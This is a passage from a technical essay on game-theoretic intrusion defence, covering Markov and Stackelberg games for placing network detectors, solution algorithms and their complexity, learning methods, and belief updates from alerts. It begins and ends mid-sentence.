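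When one host is left, the detector stays on it and the loss is zero. When two hosts are left, the formula from the one-shot game gives the value. When all three are left, a successful attack on the test machine causes a loss of 3 and leaves the two most valuable hosts, so the total damage is 3 + 0.9 × 3.75 = 6.375. The total is 11.8 for the database and 8.08 for the mail server.

| Hosts not yet taken | Expected loss from here | Coverage of database, mail server, test machine |
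|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | Full coverage of that host |
| Mail server, test machine | 2 | –, 0.67, 0.33 |
| Database, test machine | 2.31 | 0.77, –, 0.23 |
| Database, mail server | 3.75 | 0.625, 0.375, – |
| All three | 5.47 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 |

The test machine was not worth covering in the one-shot game, but in the Markov game the defender places the detector on it 14% of the time at the start. A defender who began with the one-shot coverage would lose 6.375 to an intruder who took the test machine first.

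If an exploit can fail and leave the intruder in place, a state's value appears in its own stage game, but the defender can still solve the states one at a time. The stage game built from a guess at the state's value has a value above the guess if the guess is too low and below it if the guess is too high, so the defender can keep halving the interval that contains the answer. Twenty halvings shrink it a millionfold, whatever the discount factor. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) uses the same bisection for problems with one unknown. The defender needs repeated sweeps over many states only when the attack can move back and forth between them, for example because the defender sometimes restores compromised machines, as in the model from Nguyen and colleagues.

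The number of states usually matters more for computing time. A model that records which of 20 hosts are compromised has 1,048,576 states. With one detector to place, the linear program for each state has up to 20 placement probabilities, a variable for the loss, and a constraint for each host the intruder can attack. If a computer solves each program in a millisecond, one sweep through all the states takes 17 minutes. Value iteration then takes 38 hours with 132 sweeps and 17 days with 1,375. For 40 hosts there are about 1.1 trillion states, and a single sweep would take 35 years.

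The sorting formula can replace the linear program when each detector watches one host and catching the intruder ends the game, as in the table above. Each state then takes much less computation to solve, but reducing the number of states requires a coarser model.

### Policy iteration

Value iteration keeps refining its value estimates for many sweeps after the policy has stopped changing. Policy iteration instead fully evaluates each policy before improving it. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Policy Iteration and Value Iteration* (Loff and Skomra, 2026), Ronald Howard invented policy iteration for problems with one decision-maker. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp extended it to a class of two-player games in 1966, and Eric Denardo to discounted games in 1967.

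A cautious version for the defender alternates two steps:

1. Hold the defender's policy fixed and compute the attacker's best response to it over the whole game. This is a one-player problem, called a Markov decision process. Its solution gives the policy's worst-case loss in every state.
2. Build the stage games from these losses, and replace the policy with their minimax strategies.

The policy's worst-case loss never rises in any state from one round to the next. In the new stage games, the old strategy limits the loss to the old worst-case figure, so the minimax strategy does at least as well. Using the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is therefore no worse than keeping the old one throughout. The same argument extends to two steps, three steps and so on, so the new policy is also no worse when the defender uses it permanently. The largest error shrinks at least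 as fast per round as in value iteration, though each round takes longer. The defender can also stop at any time and know exactly what the current policy guarantees.

One shortcut is to solve the stage games for both players, hold both strategies fixed, and compute the resulting loss, which requires solving only a set of linear equations. This is Newton's method applied to Shapley's equation. It is extremely fast when it converges, but it can also cycle.

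Suppose an intruder on a server either steals data, causing a loss of 3 per step, or stays hidden and uses the server's computing power, causing a loss of 1 per step. The defender either leaves the server alone or arms an automatic shutdown, which triggers only if the intruder steals. The shutdown causes a total loss of 8 and ends the attack. The discount factor is 0.75, and V is the value of the state.

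| Defender | Intruder steals | Intruder lies low |
|---|---|---|
| Leave server alone | 3 + 0.75V | 1 + 0.75V |
| Arm shutdown | 8 | 1 + 0.75V |

The solution is V = 8, where the defender always arms the shutdown and the intruder steals. If the shortcut starts from V = 0, the defender leaves the server alone and the intruder steals. Repeating those choices forever gives V = 3/0.25 = 12. At V = 12, the defender arms the shutdown and the intruder lies low, which gives V = 1/0.25 = 4. At V = 4, both players return to their first choices, and V goes back to 12.

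| Method | Successive values |
|---|---|
| Value iteration | 0, 3, 5.25, 6.94, 8 |
| Defender's policy against the attacker's best response | 0, 12, 8 |
| Both strategies held fixed | 0, 12, 4, 12, 4, … |

The cautious version avoids the loop because it never relies on the intruder continuing to lie low. Once the defender arms the shutdown, the intruder's best response is to steal, which gives 8 immediately.

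Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski modified the shortcut to make it converge. Badger, Huang and Petrik reported at the AAAI conference in 2026 that the modified method can also loop forever, and they proposed a replacement. One simple safeguard is to measure the gap between the current values and a solution of Shapley's equation, and to accept a jump only if it shrinks that gap to at most γ times its previous size. Otherwise the defender does an ordinary sweep, which always shrinks the gap by at least that much. In the server example this gives 0, 12, 10, 8.5 and 8.

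### One scan against an intruder who can wait

In the server example, all the methods that converge reach the exact answer, but in some other games they can't, even with the simplest numbers. Suppose an intruder is already inside a network and wants to steal a file worth 1. The defender can run one thorough scan, whenever they choose. If the intruder steals during the scan, they are caught and the loss is zero. If the intruder is waiting when the scan runs, it finds nothing, and the intruder then steals the file safely. If neither acts, the game continues, with a discount factor γ.

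| Defender | Intruder steals | Intruder waits |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0 | 1 |
| Don't scan | 1 | γV |

If the defender scans with probability p, stealing gives the intruder 1 − p and waiting gives p + (1 − p)γV. At the solution both equal V, so p = 1 − V and

γV² − 2V + 1 = 0.

The root between 0 and 1 is V = 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)). At γ = 1/2 this is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, which is irrational even though every number in the game is 0, 1 or 1/2. Each sweep of value iteration solves a linear program with rational data, which has a rational optimal value, so no finite number of sweeps can reach this answer exactly. The sweeps give 1/2, 4/7, 7/12 and 24/41, and the last of these is correct to three decimal places, which is more than accurate enough for a defender whose losses are rough estimates.

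The intruder's probability of stealing in each round is the same as the defender's probability of scanning. Both fall as the discount factor rises:

| Discount factor | Value to the intruder | Probability that each player acts in a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| 0.9 | 0.760 | 0.240 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.010 |

Without time pressure, each player does better by letting the other move first. A defender can create that pressure by reinstalling the machine regularly. Raising the chance of a reinstallation from 1% to 10% per round lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 and the expected loss from 0.91 to 0.76, without any more scans.

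The undiscounted game (γ = 1) has a value of 1. An intruder who steals with probability ε in each round eventually succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, because the defender's one scan catches them with probability at most ε. But an intruder with ε = 0 never steals, so the intruder can get arbitrarily close to 1 but has no optimal strategy. Value iteration converges very slowly. It gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which are the values of the earlier inspection game with one check and two, three or four nights. Getting within a millionth of the answer takes about a million sweeps.

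In games with more states, the probabilities can become far smaller. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) note in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* that near-optimal play in undiscounted games can require doubly exponentially small probabilities for both players. For example, 2^(−2ⁿ) is about 10⁻³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Writing a strategy with such probabilities as ordinary fractions can take exponential space.

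### When a polynomial-time claim is true

Papers on Markov games often mention polynomial time, but what that means depends on whether the players move simultaneously, whether the defender wants exact or approximate values, and whether the discount factor is fixed in advance or part of the input.

For a fixed discount factor, value iteration approximates the values in polynomial time, because the number of sweeps depends only on the required accuracy and each sweep solves one linear program per state. Soleymani and Farina point out that value iteration can take exponential time in Shapley's games if the discount factor is part of the input. For example, a discount factor of 1 − 2⁻³⁰ needs only thirty binary digits, but guaranteeing a millionfold reduction in error then takes about 15 billion sweeps.

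Several faster methods appeared in 2026. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm of theirs whose sweep count is proportional to the number of states times the number of digits of accuracy, however close the discount factor is to 1. But choosing the lists of values on which to run those sweeps could take exponential time. Vladimir Feodorov and Sebastian Haslebacher reduced the total time to subexponential, using a theorem from Chen and colleagues that splits a large problem into two smaller ones.

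Soleymani and Farina brought the running time down to quasipolynomial in October. A quasipolynomial bound grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains the correct values, with one dimension for each state. In every round, it moves one of the two opposite faces inwards in each dimension. This shortens every side by an eighth, so 104 rounds shorten each side about a millionfold. Most of the running time goes into working out which faces can safely move. The algorithm does this by solving smaller problems, each with about half the states, and taking a majority vote over many weakly reliable answers.

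In November, Lu and colleagues proved a lemma about functions that never increase the largest difference between corresponding entries of two lists of numbers. They adapt the price search from OpenAI's work on strongly polynomial linear programming to find approximate fixed points of any such function, in time polynomial in the length of the lists and the number of digits of accuracy wanted. For a contraction with factor γ, the search can also get within any chosen distance of the true fixed point, in time that grows polynomially with the number of digits needed to write 1 − γ. One sweep of value iteration is such a contraction, and linear programming can evaluate it, so approximating the values of a simultaneous-move discounted game takes polynomial time even when the discount factor is part of the input.

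The result has no practical use yet, because the bound on the price search still includes the number of states raised to the sixtieth power, which is about 10³⁶ for only four states.

| Type of game | Fixed discount factor | Discount factor in the input | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous moves, approximate values | Polynomial | Polynomial | Easy to check, no polynomial algorithm known |
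| Simultaneous moves, exact values | Can be irrational | At least as hard as SQRT-SUM | At least as hard as PosSLP |
| Turn-based, exact values | Strongly polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |

**Simultaneous moves without discounting.** A defender who only cares whether the intruder ever reaches the data store has no reason to discount. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that approximating the value of such a game is in TFNP, the class of problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Earlier work needed an oracle, a hypothetical device that solves NP problems in one step, to check solutions. The new result also covers long-run average losses and discount factors doubly exponentially close to 1. Writing down such a discount factor can take exponentially many digits, so the polynomial algorithm for discounted games doesn't solve this case.

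**Exact answers for simultaneous moves.** Because values can be irrational, the usual exact question is whether a game's value reaches some threshold. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) cites a proof that finding exactly optimal strategies in a discounted game is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, the problem of deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number. Nobody knows whether SQRT-SUM is in NP, because two such sums can agree for very many digits before they differ. For undiscounted games, Asadi and Chatterjee show that the threshold question is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. The number may have exponentially many digits. They also place an upper limit on the threshold question's difficulty by reducing it to deciding whether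 a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

Some simultaneous-move games do have rational solutions. Hansen and Nie list games in which only one player's actions affect the next state, and zero-sum games in which one player controls the next state but which player does so depends on the current state. The first group would include a network where alerts reduce the damage from an attack but never stop the intruder from moving on. The one-scan game belongs to neither group, because it continues only if both players hold back.

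**Turn-based games.** If the intruder can see where the detector is before each step, the players in effect take turns. Both then have optimal strategies that don't randomise, as Shapley observed, and exact solutions are much easier to find. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that policy iteration solves these games in strongly polynomial time when the discount factor γ is constant. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), so it becomes weak as γ approaches 1.

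The general case stayed open for decades. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that finds the positions with a non-negative long-run average payoff in quasipolynomial time. For an input of length L, it takes at most 2^(c(log L)²) operations, where c is a constant. If L is 1,000 bits and c is 1, that is about 10³⁰, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2¹⁰⁰⁰. By 28 November, Kalai had reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games where the players take turns. Papers from a few weeks earlier, including those by Loff and Skomra and by Asadi and Chatterjee, list this as an open problem.

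The November result from Lu and colleagues, which they prove using the lemma above, gives exact solutions for games with a fixed number of random positions, where chance decides the next move. The number of operations doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs or on the probabilities. The method removes the random positions one at a time, replacing each with an end point of unknown value and then working out that value. The exponent in the running time grows in proportion to 2ᵏ, where k is the number of random positions. In a security game, every exploit that may fail creates a random position, and with ten such positions 2ᵏ is 1,024.

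Even where a polynomial bound applies, it is polynomial in the number of states, which may grow exponentially with the number of hosts. A defender can therefore approximate the values of a Markov game in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed and the model's states are already listed.

Loff and Skomra write that value and policy iteration work very well in practice, although researchers have built games that force them to run for exponential time. To explain this, they add a small random error to every payoff. For turn-based games with no random positions, they prove that a version of each method then finishes, with high probability, in time polynomial in the number of states and in 1/ρ, where ρ is the size of the error. Payoffs in security games are rough estimates, so a carefully balanced bad case is unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous moves or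 exploits that succeed by chance, so it offers only indirect reassurance for most detector placement problems.

### Learning when the probabilities are unknown

All these methods need the transition probabilities, such as the chance that an unmonitored exploit succeeds. In 1994 Michael Littman proposed minimax-Q, an algorithm that learns from repeated play instead. It keeps an estimate Q(s, d, a) of the total expected loss for every state s, defender action d and attacker action a. After each step, with immediate loss ℓ and next state s′, it updates one estimate:

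Q(s, d, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, d, a) + α [ℓ + γV(s′)].

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and V(s′) is the minimax value of the table of estimates for s′, which the algorithm finds by linear programming. If the attack has ended, V(s′) is zero. The estimates approach the true values if the players keep trying every combination of actions in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

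In the state with two exploits worth 10, the correct estimate is 6.45 for an unwatched exploit and 0 for a watched one. Suppose all the estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and the first intruder succeeds through exploit A while the detector is on B. The estimate for that combination rises to 1 and the other three stay at zero. The minimax strategy for this table always keeps the detector on A, which leaves B open. The defender therefore has to keep trying other placements while learning, including some that look bad.

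A defender could instead use ordinary Q-learning, which treats the attacker as part of the environment and keeps one estimate for each of the defender's own actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this among the links between games and one-player learning that fail. The attacker is learning too, so the environment changes and the defender's earlier estimates no longer apply. Littman tested both methods on a simplified soccer game. Players trained with ordinary Q-learning won no games against opponents trained to beat them, while minimax-Q players won about a third.

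Tansu Alpcan and Tamer Başar applied these methods to intrusion detection in 2006. In their zero-sum Markov game, a network of sensors reports attacks to a detection system, and a Markov chain describes the state of the sensors. Players who know the probabilities can compute their strategies in advance. For players with less information, Alpcan and Başar used Q-learning, including minimax-Q, and studied the results in numerical examples.

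Learning takes a great deal of data. For turn-based discounted games, *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity* gives an algorithm that needs about

1/((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples for every action in every state to find a strategy within ε of optimal, leaving out logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better. If the loss in each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total loss is at most 10. Getting within 0.1 of the optimum then takes on the order of 100,000 samples per action. At a discount factor of 0.99 the total can reach 100, and the same relative accuracy takes about a million. With simultaneous moves, a method like minimax-Q needs data on every combination of the two players' actions, so the total grows with the product of their numbers.

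A network with one serious attack in a hundred days will never produce that many samples, so in practice the learning has to happen in a simulator. The minimax-Q update also requires the attacker's action and the resulting state after every step, and the defender has no record of either when an intruder gets past the detectors.

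## Committing to a strategy when a multi-stage game is not zero-sum

Detectors slow a network down. In *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*, Sengupta (2020) reports that in tests on a network of 15 virtual machines, throughput fell from 18 to 6 gigabits a second as the number of detectors rose from 1 to 15. The slowdown is a loss to the defender but no gain to the intruder, so a game that counts it isn't zero-sum.

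In a one-shot game, crediting this cost to the attacker is harmless if the credit is the same for all the attacker's actions. In a Markov game, even an equal credit can badly distort the solution, because the attacker's actions can affect how long the defender keeps incurring the cost.

Suppose an intruder on a server can either steal data worth 10 or wait. Monitoring costs the defender 2 per step and always stops a theft, and any attempted theft ends the game. The discount factor is 0.9. If the defender monitors with probability p at each step, an immediate theft causes an expected loss of 2p + 10(1 − p), and an intruder who waits forever causes an expected loss of 2p/(1 − 0.9) = 20p. The zero-sum solution makes these equal, at p = 0.36 and a loss of 7.14. Its monitoring probability is low because a zero-sum intruder would wait forever just to raise the defender's monitoring costs. A real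 thief prefers to steal at once, because waiting only delays the gain. Against that thief, a defender who monitors 99% of the time has an expected loss of only 2.08.

### The attacker's decision problem

Suppose the defender commits to a policy that assigns a mixed strategy to each state, and the attacker learns it. As in policy iteration, the attacker then faces a Markov decision process, because averaging over the defender's actions gives the expected gain and next-state probabilities for each of the attacker's actions. The attacker therefore always has a best response that picks one fixed action in each state.

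In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass (2026) use this idea to model detector placement on attack graphs. The defender returns at random times to inspect a chosen set of machines, and between visits the attacker takes a random number of steps towards a critical asset. The game is zero-sum, and the payoff is the probability that the attacker reaches the asset. Kouam and Rass allow only fixed placements because they expect organisations to find randomised responses hard to carry out.

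Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, write the general problem as one program. Let x(d | s) be the probability that the defender takes action d in state s, and let q(a | s) be 1 if the attacker chooses action a there and 0 otherwise. V(s) is the defender's expected total loss from state s and W(s) is the attacker's expected total gain. L(s, x, a) and G(s, x, a) are the loss and gain from action a, including the discounted value of the next state. If the attack starts in state s with probability β(s), the program, rewritten in terms of losses, is:

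- minimise Σ β(s) V(s)
- subject to x(d | s) ≥ 0 and Σ_d x(d | s) = 1 in every state
- Σₐ q(a | s) = 1, with every q(a | s) equal to 0 or 1
- 0 ≤ W(s) − G(s, x, a) ≤ M(1 − q(a | s))
- L(s, x, a) − V(s) ≤ M(1 − q(a | s)).

As in DOBSS, M is a very large number. The fourth line forces the attacker to choose a best response, and the last line makes the defender's payoff depend on that response.

The program is hard to solve because L and G multiply the unknown probabilities x by the unknown values V and W. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore restrict each probability to a short list of values. Each product then involves a yes-or-no variable and can be expressed with linear constraints. They tested the restricted program with five probability levels on 100 random games with two actions per player in each state. With six states, it took 25 seconds on average, while the original took 33 minutes. The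 restricted program also produced better policies, because the solver for the original often stopped at a poor answer and found no valid policy in a fifth of the games.

The paper also bounds the error from using a grid of probabilities, but the proof assumes that some grid point close to the best commitment leads the attacker to make the same choice. If that choice is best for the attacker only within a narrow range of probabilities, a coarse grid can miss the range. A defender should therefore refine the grid and check that the answer stays about the same.

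The two sides' payoffs can differ even when they value the targets equally, for example if the attacker dislikes risk. Vorobeychik and Singh model this case with a boat patrolling five targets around New York Harbor. The more the attacker dislikes risk, the more targets the boat should visit, because uncertainty deters such an attacker. The effect fades if the attacker is patient enough to wait until the boat has committed to a distant target.

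### Why solving each state separately can fail

In a zero-sum game, the defender can solve one stage game per state, using the values of later states. When the game is not zero-sum, the defender can miss the best commitment by computing a Stackelberg solution in each state the same way.

Suppose an intruder on an outer server can steal data there, in which case the intruder gains 2 and the defender loses 6. The intruder can instead move to an inner machine, where a theft gains them 4 and the defender loses 3. The defender's only detector is on the inner machine. When switched on, it stops any theft there, and both players get 0. The game ends after one attempted theft, so discounting is unnecessary.

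Working backwards, the defender finds it best to monitor the inner machine all the time. The intruder then has nothing to gain inside, so it steals from the outer server and the defender loses 6. If the defender instead commits to monitoring the inner machine half the time, a theft there is worth 2 to the intruder, the same as a theft from the outer server. If the intruder breaks this tie in the defender's favour, it moves inwards and the defender's expected loss falls to 1.5. Monitoring 49% of the time makes the intruder strictly prefer the inner machine, for an expected loss of 1.53. In a zero-sum game, the defender could not gain by making the inner machine more attractive, because any increase in the intruder's gain would be an equal loss to the defender.

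The best commitment may also depend on what has already happened. Vorobeychik and Singh give an example from Vincent Conitzer, restated here as an intrusion. In the first step, an intruder can steal a file or leave it alone. Stealing it gains the intruder 1, and the defender loses 100. In the second step, the defender can cut off the intruder's access, in which case the intruder loses 100 and the defender loses nothing. The second step is the same state whether or not the intruder stole the file, so a policy that depends only on the state treats both cases alike, and stealing always leaves the intruder 1 better off. A defender who commits to cutting off access only after a theft deters the theft and loses nothing.

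This example refuted a theorem in the paper's conference version, which said that policies based only on the state always suffice. Recording the theft in the state would let such a policy include the threat, but solving state by state could still leave it out. Cutting off access after the file is stolen gains the defender nothing, so this method will never select it if it reduces the defender's payoff even slightly. The threat also works only if the defender learns of the theft, which limits its use in intrusion detection.

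Signals can help too. *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which the second player can stop at once and take 1, leaving the first player with nothing, or continue to a second stage. In that stage, each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 2 and the second gets almost nothing. If both choose B, the first player gets nothing and the second gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. No ordinary commitment earns the first player anything, because the second player continues only if they expect the outcome that favours them.

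But suppose the first player commits to choosing with a coin biased very slightly towards the second option, and to announcing the result after the second player continues. The second player then expects just over 1 from continuing, and the first player gets almost 1. Such signals never help the player who commits in a one-shot game.

### How hard the best commitment is to compute

Letchford and colleagues work out the difficulty for different kinds of commitment:

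| What the defender's policy can depend on | Without signals | With signals |
|---|---|---|
| The current state only | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The state and a fixed number of past steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard | Approximation algorithm |

The proof for the first row encodes the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Several clauses lead to the same variable's state, where a defender without memory must use one strategy for all of them. A defender who remembered the clause could use a different strategy for each, so the proof for unlimited memory without signals uses the knapsack problem instead. There, each threat the defender adds is useful later but makes the opponent less willing to enter the game, so the defender must choose the most valuable set of threats that the opponent will still accept.

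With signals and full memory, the defender can use QPACE, an algorithm that stores a set of achievable payoff pairs for each state instead of a single value. Letchford and colleagues adapted it by dropping the requirement that the leader's actions be rational at every step. In random games, its running time grew about linearly with the number of states. In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) object that earlier methods of this kind, including QPACE, lack the formal analysis to support their main claims.

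Gan and Majumdar give an algorithm that, with one attacker, provably gets within ε of the defender's best result, provided that the attacker ignores gains smaller than δ. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the attacker acts on every gain, however small, even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard. For games in which the players take turns, *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly as the required accuracy rises.

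### Detector placement in a cloud network

Sengupta and colleagues apply a general-sum Markov game to the three-server network that the 2018 zero-sum model used. Detection is no longer perfect, and an intruder who triggers it returns to the start of the attack. After the intruder has taken the directory server, the payoffs are as follows, with the defender's loss first and the attacker's gain second:

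| Defender monitors | Attacker does nothing | Attack on web server | Attack on file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 7, 7 | 10, 10 |
| Web server | 2, 0 | −6, −8 | 12, 10 |
| File server | 3, 0 | 10, 7 | −5, −8 |

In every cell, the defender's loss is the attacker's gain plus the monitoring cost. Crediting that cost to the attacker therefore does no harm when this stage is considered alone. The defender's best commitment is to monitor the web server 45% of the time and the file server 55%, for a loss of 2.73. Leaving the cost out of the model gives the same placement.

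In the first stage, leaving out the monitoring cost does matter. An attack on the directory server gains the intruder 5 if the defender isn't monitoring and loses them 5 if the defender is. Monitoring costs the defender 2. If that cost is ignored, any monitoring probability from 50% to 100% looks equally good, because each holds the intruder's gain to zero. Once the cost is counted, 50% is best, because the defender's expected loss is 1 rather than as much as 2.

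Sengupta judged Vorobeychik and Singh's program too slow to solve the full game for a real network, which has many states. Sengupta's method instead finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium in each state, updates the values and repeats. It can stop early and still return a policy, but it can miss commitments like monitoring the inner machine half the time. The convergence proof for zero-sum value iteration also doesn't apply, because a small change in the attacker's values can change which action they choose and make the defender's loss jump.

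At a discount factor of 0.8, the resulting policy has the defender monitor the directory server 90.3% of the time at the first stage. At the second stage, the defender splits time between the web server (53.9%) and the file server (46.1%), and once the intruder controls the web server, the defender always monitors the file server. In the zero-sum model, the defender monitored the directory server only 59.6% of the time, but the payoffs and detection rates changed as well, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of dropping the zero-sum assumption.

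Sengupta compares this policy with a Nash equilibrium and two baselines for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.95. The Nash and Stackelberg values are the same. The first baseline, the uniform policy from the 2018 tests, does much worse wherever the defender has a choice. The second, the minimax policy of a zero-sum game that ignores monitoring costs, does worse in the first two stages and equally well in the third, where the threat to the file server outweighs any cost.

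A second test covered eight virtual machines with 66 known flaws. The Stackelberg policy again had a better value than the uniform one in the three states shown, but Sengupta didn't test the minimax policy there. As in the 2018 tests, all these values were computed in the model.

Sengupta and colleagues use the subset condition from one-shot security games to explain why Nash and Stackelberg match. They conclude that the Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy of the Markov game if, in every state, the defender can deploy any subset of each permitted set of detectors. Their proof extends the one-shot theorem by noting that the condition doesn't depend on future payoffs.

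The condition doesn't guarantee that the best commitment for the whole game is a Nash strategy. The example with the inner machine meets the condition, since the defender has one detector and can switch it off. But the best commitment there, monitoring half the time, isn't a Nash strategy, because the defender would gain by monitoring all the time once the intruder goes inwards. The condition isn't enough for the state-by-state solution either, because the one-shot theorem also requires payoffs that depend only on whether the attacked target is covered. The table doesn't meet this requirement, since the defender loses 7 or 10 when it misses an attack on the web server, depending on what else it is monitoring.

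### Learning against unknown attacker types

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) considers a defender who doesn't know the game's parameters. The defender also doesn't know which type of attacker is present, such as an amateur with ready-made tools or a state agency, but has a probability for each type.

A poster from the same year, *Learning Movement Policies in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, outlines the algorithm. In each round of simulated play, the algorithm draws an attacker type, draws the players' actions from the current policy, and uses the rewards to update the estimates for the defender and for that type. It is a Stackelberg counterpart to minimax-Q and also needs a simulator. Real intruders won't report their rewards, so the simulator uses assumed motives for each type. The method can therefore learn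 how the network responds to attacks, but not what intruders want.

### Zero-determinant strategies as a cheaper substitute

*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to avoid computing a Stackelberg strategy. The defender repeatedly plays the same one-shot security game, covering one of K targets each round. The probability of covering each target depends on which target the defender covered and which the attacker chose in the previous round.

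William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that a player can choose such probabilities so that the long-run average payoffs D and A of the two players satisfy

aD + bA + c = 0,

whatever the opponent does. The player chooses the constants a, b and c within limits that the payoffs set. With a = 0, for example, the defender fixes the attacker's average payoff.

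This relation doesn't by itself limit the defender's losses. In a zero-sum game, D + A = 0 under every strategy, including one that never moves the detector. Cheng and colleagues also prove that a zero-determinant strategy can never beat the Stackelberg strategy, which follows from how the Stackelberg strategy is defined. They give conditions under which the two are equally good, but those conditions are odd for a security game. With three or more targets, the conditions imply that an attacker caught on the defender's preferred target does at least as well as one who succeeds against any other target, with at most one exception.

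Such a strategy may not exist. The existence theorem requires that, when each target is plotted as a point showing the two players' payoffs from an unprotected attack, all but two of the points lie on a single straight line. With five targets, three separately estimated points would have to line up. In a test on connected devices, the loss compared with the Stackelberg strategy was small and sometimes zero, but the payoffs there were highly structured, which made the test a favourable case.

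Cheng and colleagues' speed comparison is unfair because it sets their method, whose running time grows as K³, against a general mixed-integer program with a worst case of 2^(K³). A defender could instead repeat the best one-shot commitment, which requires solving one small linear program per target, and specialised algorithms have solved one-shot games with a million targets.

A defender who can see every past attack, as a zero-determinant strategy requires, has a stronger option, which Letchford and colleagues call a grim-trigger strategy. The defender chooses the long-run mix of outcomes that suits them best, as long as the attacker gets at least the lowest payoff the defender could hold them to, and threatens to hold the attacker to that payoff forever if the attacker deviates. When only long-run averages matter, solving two linear programs is enough to find the best grim-trigger strategy,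 and no other commitment does better.

Cheng and colleagues leave Markov games to future work, so their method doesn't yet apply to multi-stage attacks. Even in a one-stage game, a defender who misses some attacks couldn't use the method, because the defender must know the last attack to choose the next placement.

### When the zero-sum model is good enough

A zero-sum Markov game is a safe simplification when the intruder's gain is proportional to the defender's damage, both players discount the future at the same rate, and the model uses a fixed number of detectors instead of monitoring costs. The minimax policy is then the defender's best commitment, and the defender can find it by solving the game state by state.

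The zero-sum model misplaces detectors when monitoring costs build up over time and are counted as the intruder's gain. On the server, for example, its solution is to monitor 36% of the time instead of nearly always. The model also misplaces detectors when the intruder's goals differ from what the defender most wants to protect. In that case, the minimax policy for the defender's own losses still limits the expected loss, but the limit may be much higher than necessary.

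Whether to depart from it depends on how well the defender knows the intruder's aims. In the example with the inner machine, monitoring half the time lowers the defender's loss by 4.5, compared with monitoring all the time, if the intruder's values are as assumed. It raises the loss by 1.5 if the intruder would attack the inner machine regardless. If these are the only two possibilities, monitoring half the time is better when the assumed values have more than a 25% chance of being right.

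## Placing detectors when the attacker's position is hidden

A Markov-game policy chooses where to place detectors based on the state, so a defender who sees only alerts can't follow it directly. Acting on the most likely state works badly when attacks are rare, because "no intrusion" usually remains the most likely state even after an alert. Treating every alert as an intrusion is no better, because the defender then places detectors mostly in response to false alarms.

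Alerts still help the defender. In the two-step attack with one detector, the expected loss was 2.32 for a defender who saw the state and 2.86 for one who saw nothing. The expected loss for a defender with alerts is in this range, since they can always ignore the alerts. To use the alerts well, the defender needs a belief, which is a probability for each place the intruder might be.

### From alerts to a belief

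Suppose there is a 1% chance that an intruder is on the entry host. Each hour, the detector there raises an alert with probability 90% if the intruder is present and 5% if not. In 10,000 such hours, the intruder is present in 100, which produce 90 alerts, and absent in 9,900, which produce 495. After one alert, the chance of an intruder is therefore 90 in 585, or 15%. In general, an alert changes a belief b to

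0.9b / [0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)].

A second independent alert raises the belief to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%. An hour without alerts at the start would have lowered the belief from 1% to 0.1%.

The belief after two alerts depends on whether the alerts are independent and on the error rates. If whatever set off the first alert would always set off the second, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 15%. If the alerts are independent but the false-alarm rate is really 10%, they justify a belief of only 45%.

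The defender's best action depends on the possible losses as well as the belief about where the attacker is. If the defender loses 1 unit by isolating the entry host and 10 by leaving an intruder there, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of an intruder there is above 10%, so one alert is enough. If isolation loses 3 units instead, the threshold rises to 30% and the defender needs two alerts.

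The intruder may also move between alerts. Suppose that after the first alert, an intruder on the entry host has a 30% chance of moving to an inner host in the next hour. The defender moves the detector to the inner host, where it has the same error rates.

| | No intruder | On entry host | On inner host |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first alert | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0% |
| One hour later, before any new evidence | 84.6% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
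| If the inner detector stays silent | 88.3% | 11.2% | 0.5% |
| If the inner detector raises an alert | 47.4% | 6.0% | 46.6% |

A placement therefore determines what the defender learns as well as what the detector can stop. The general rule for updating the belief is

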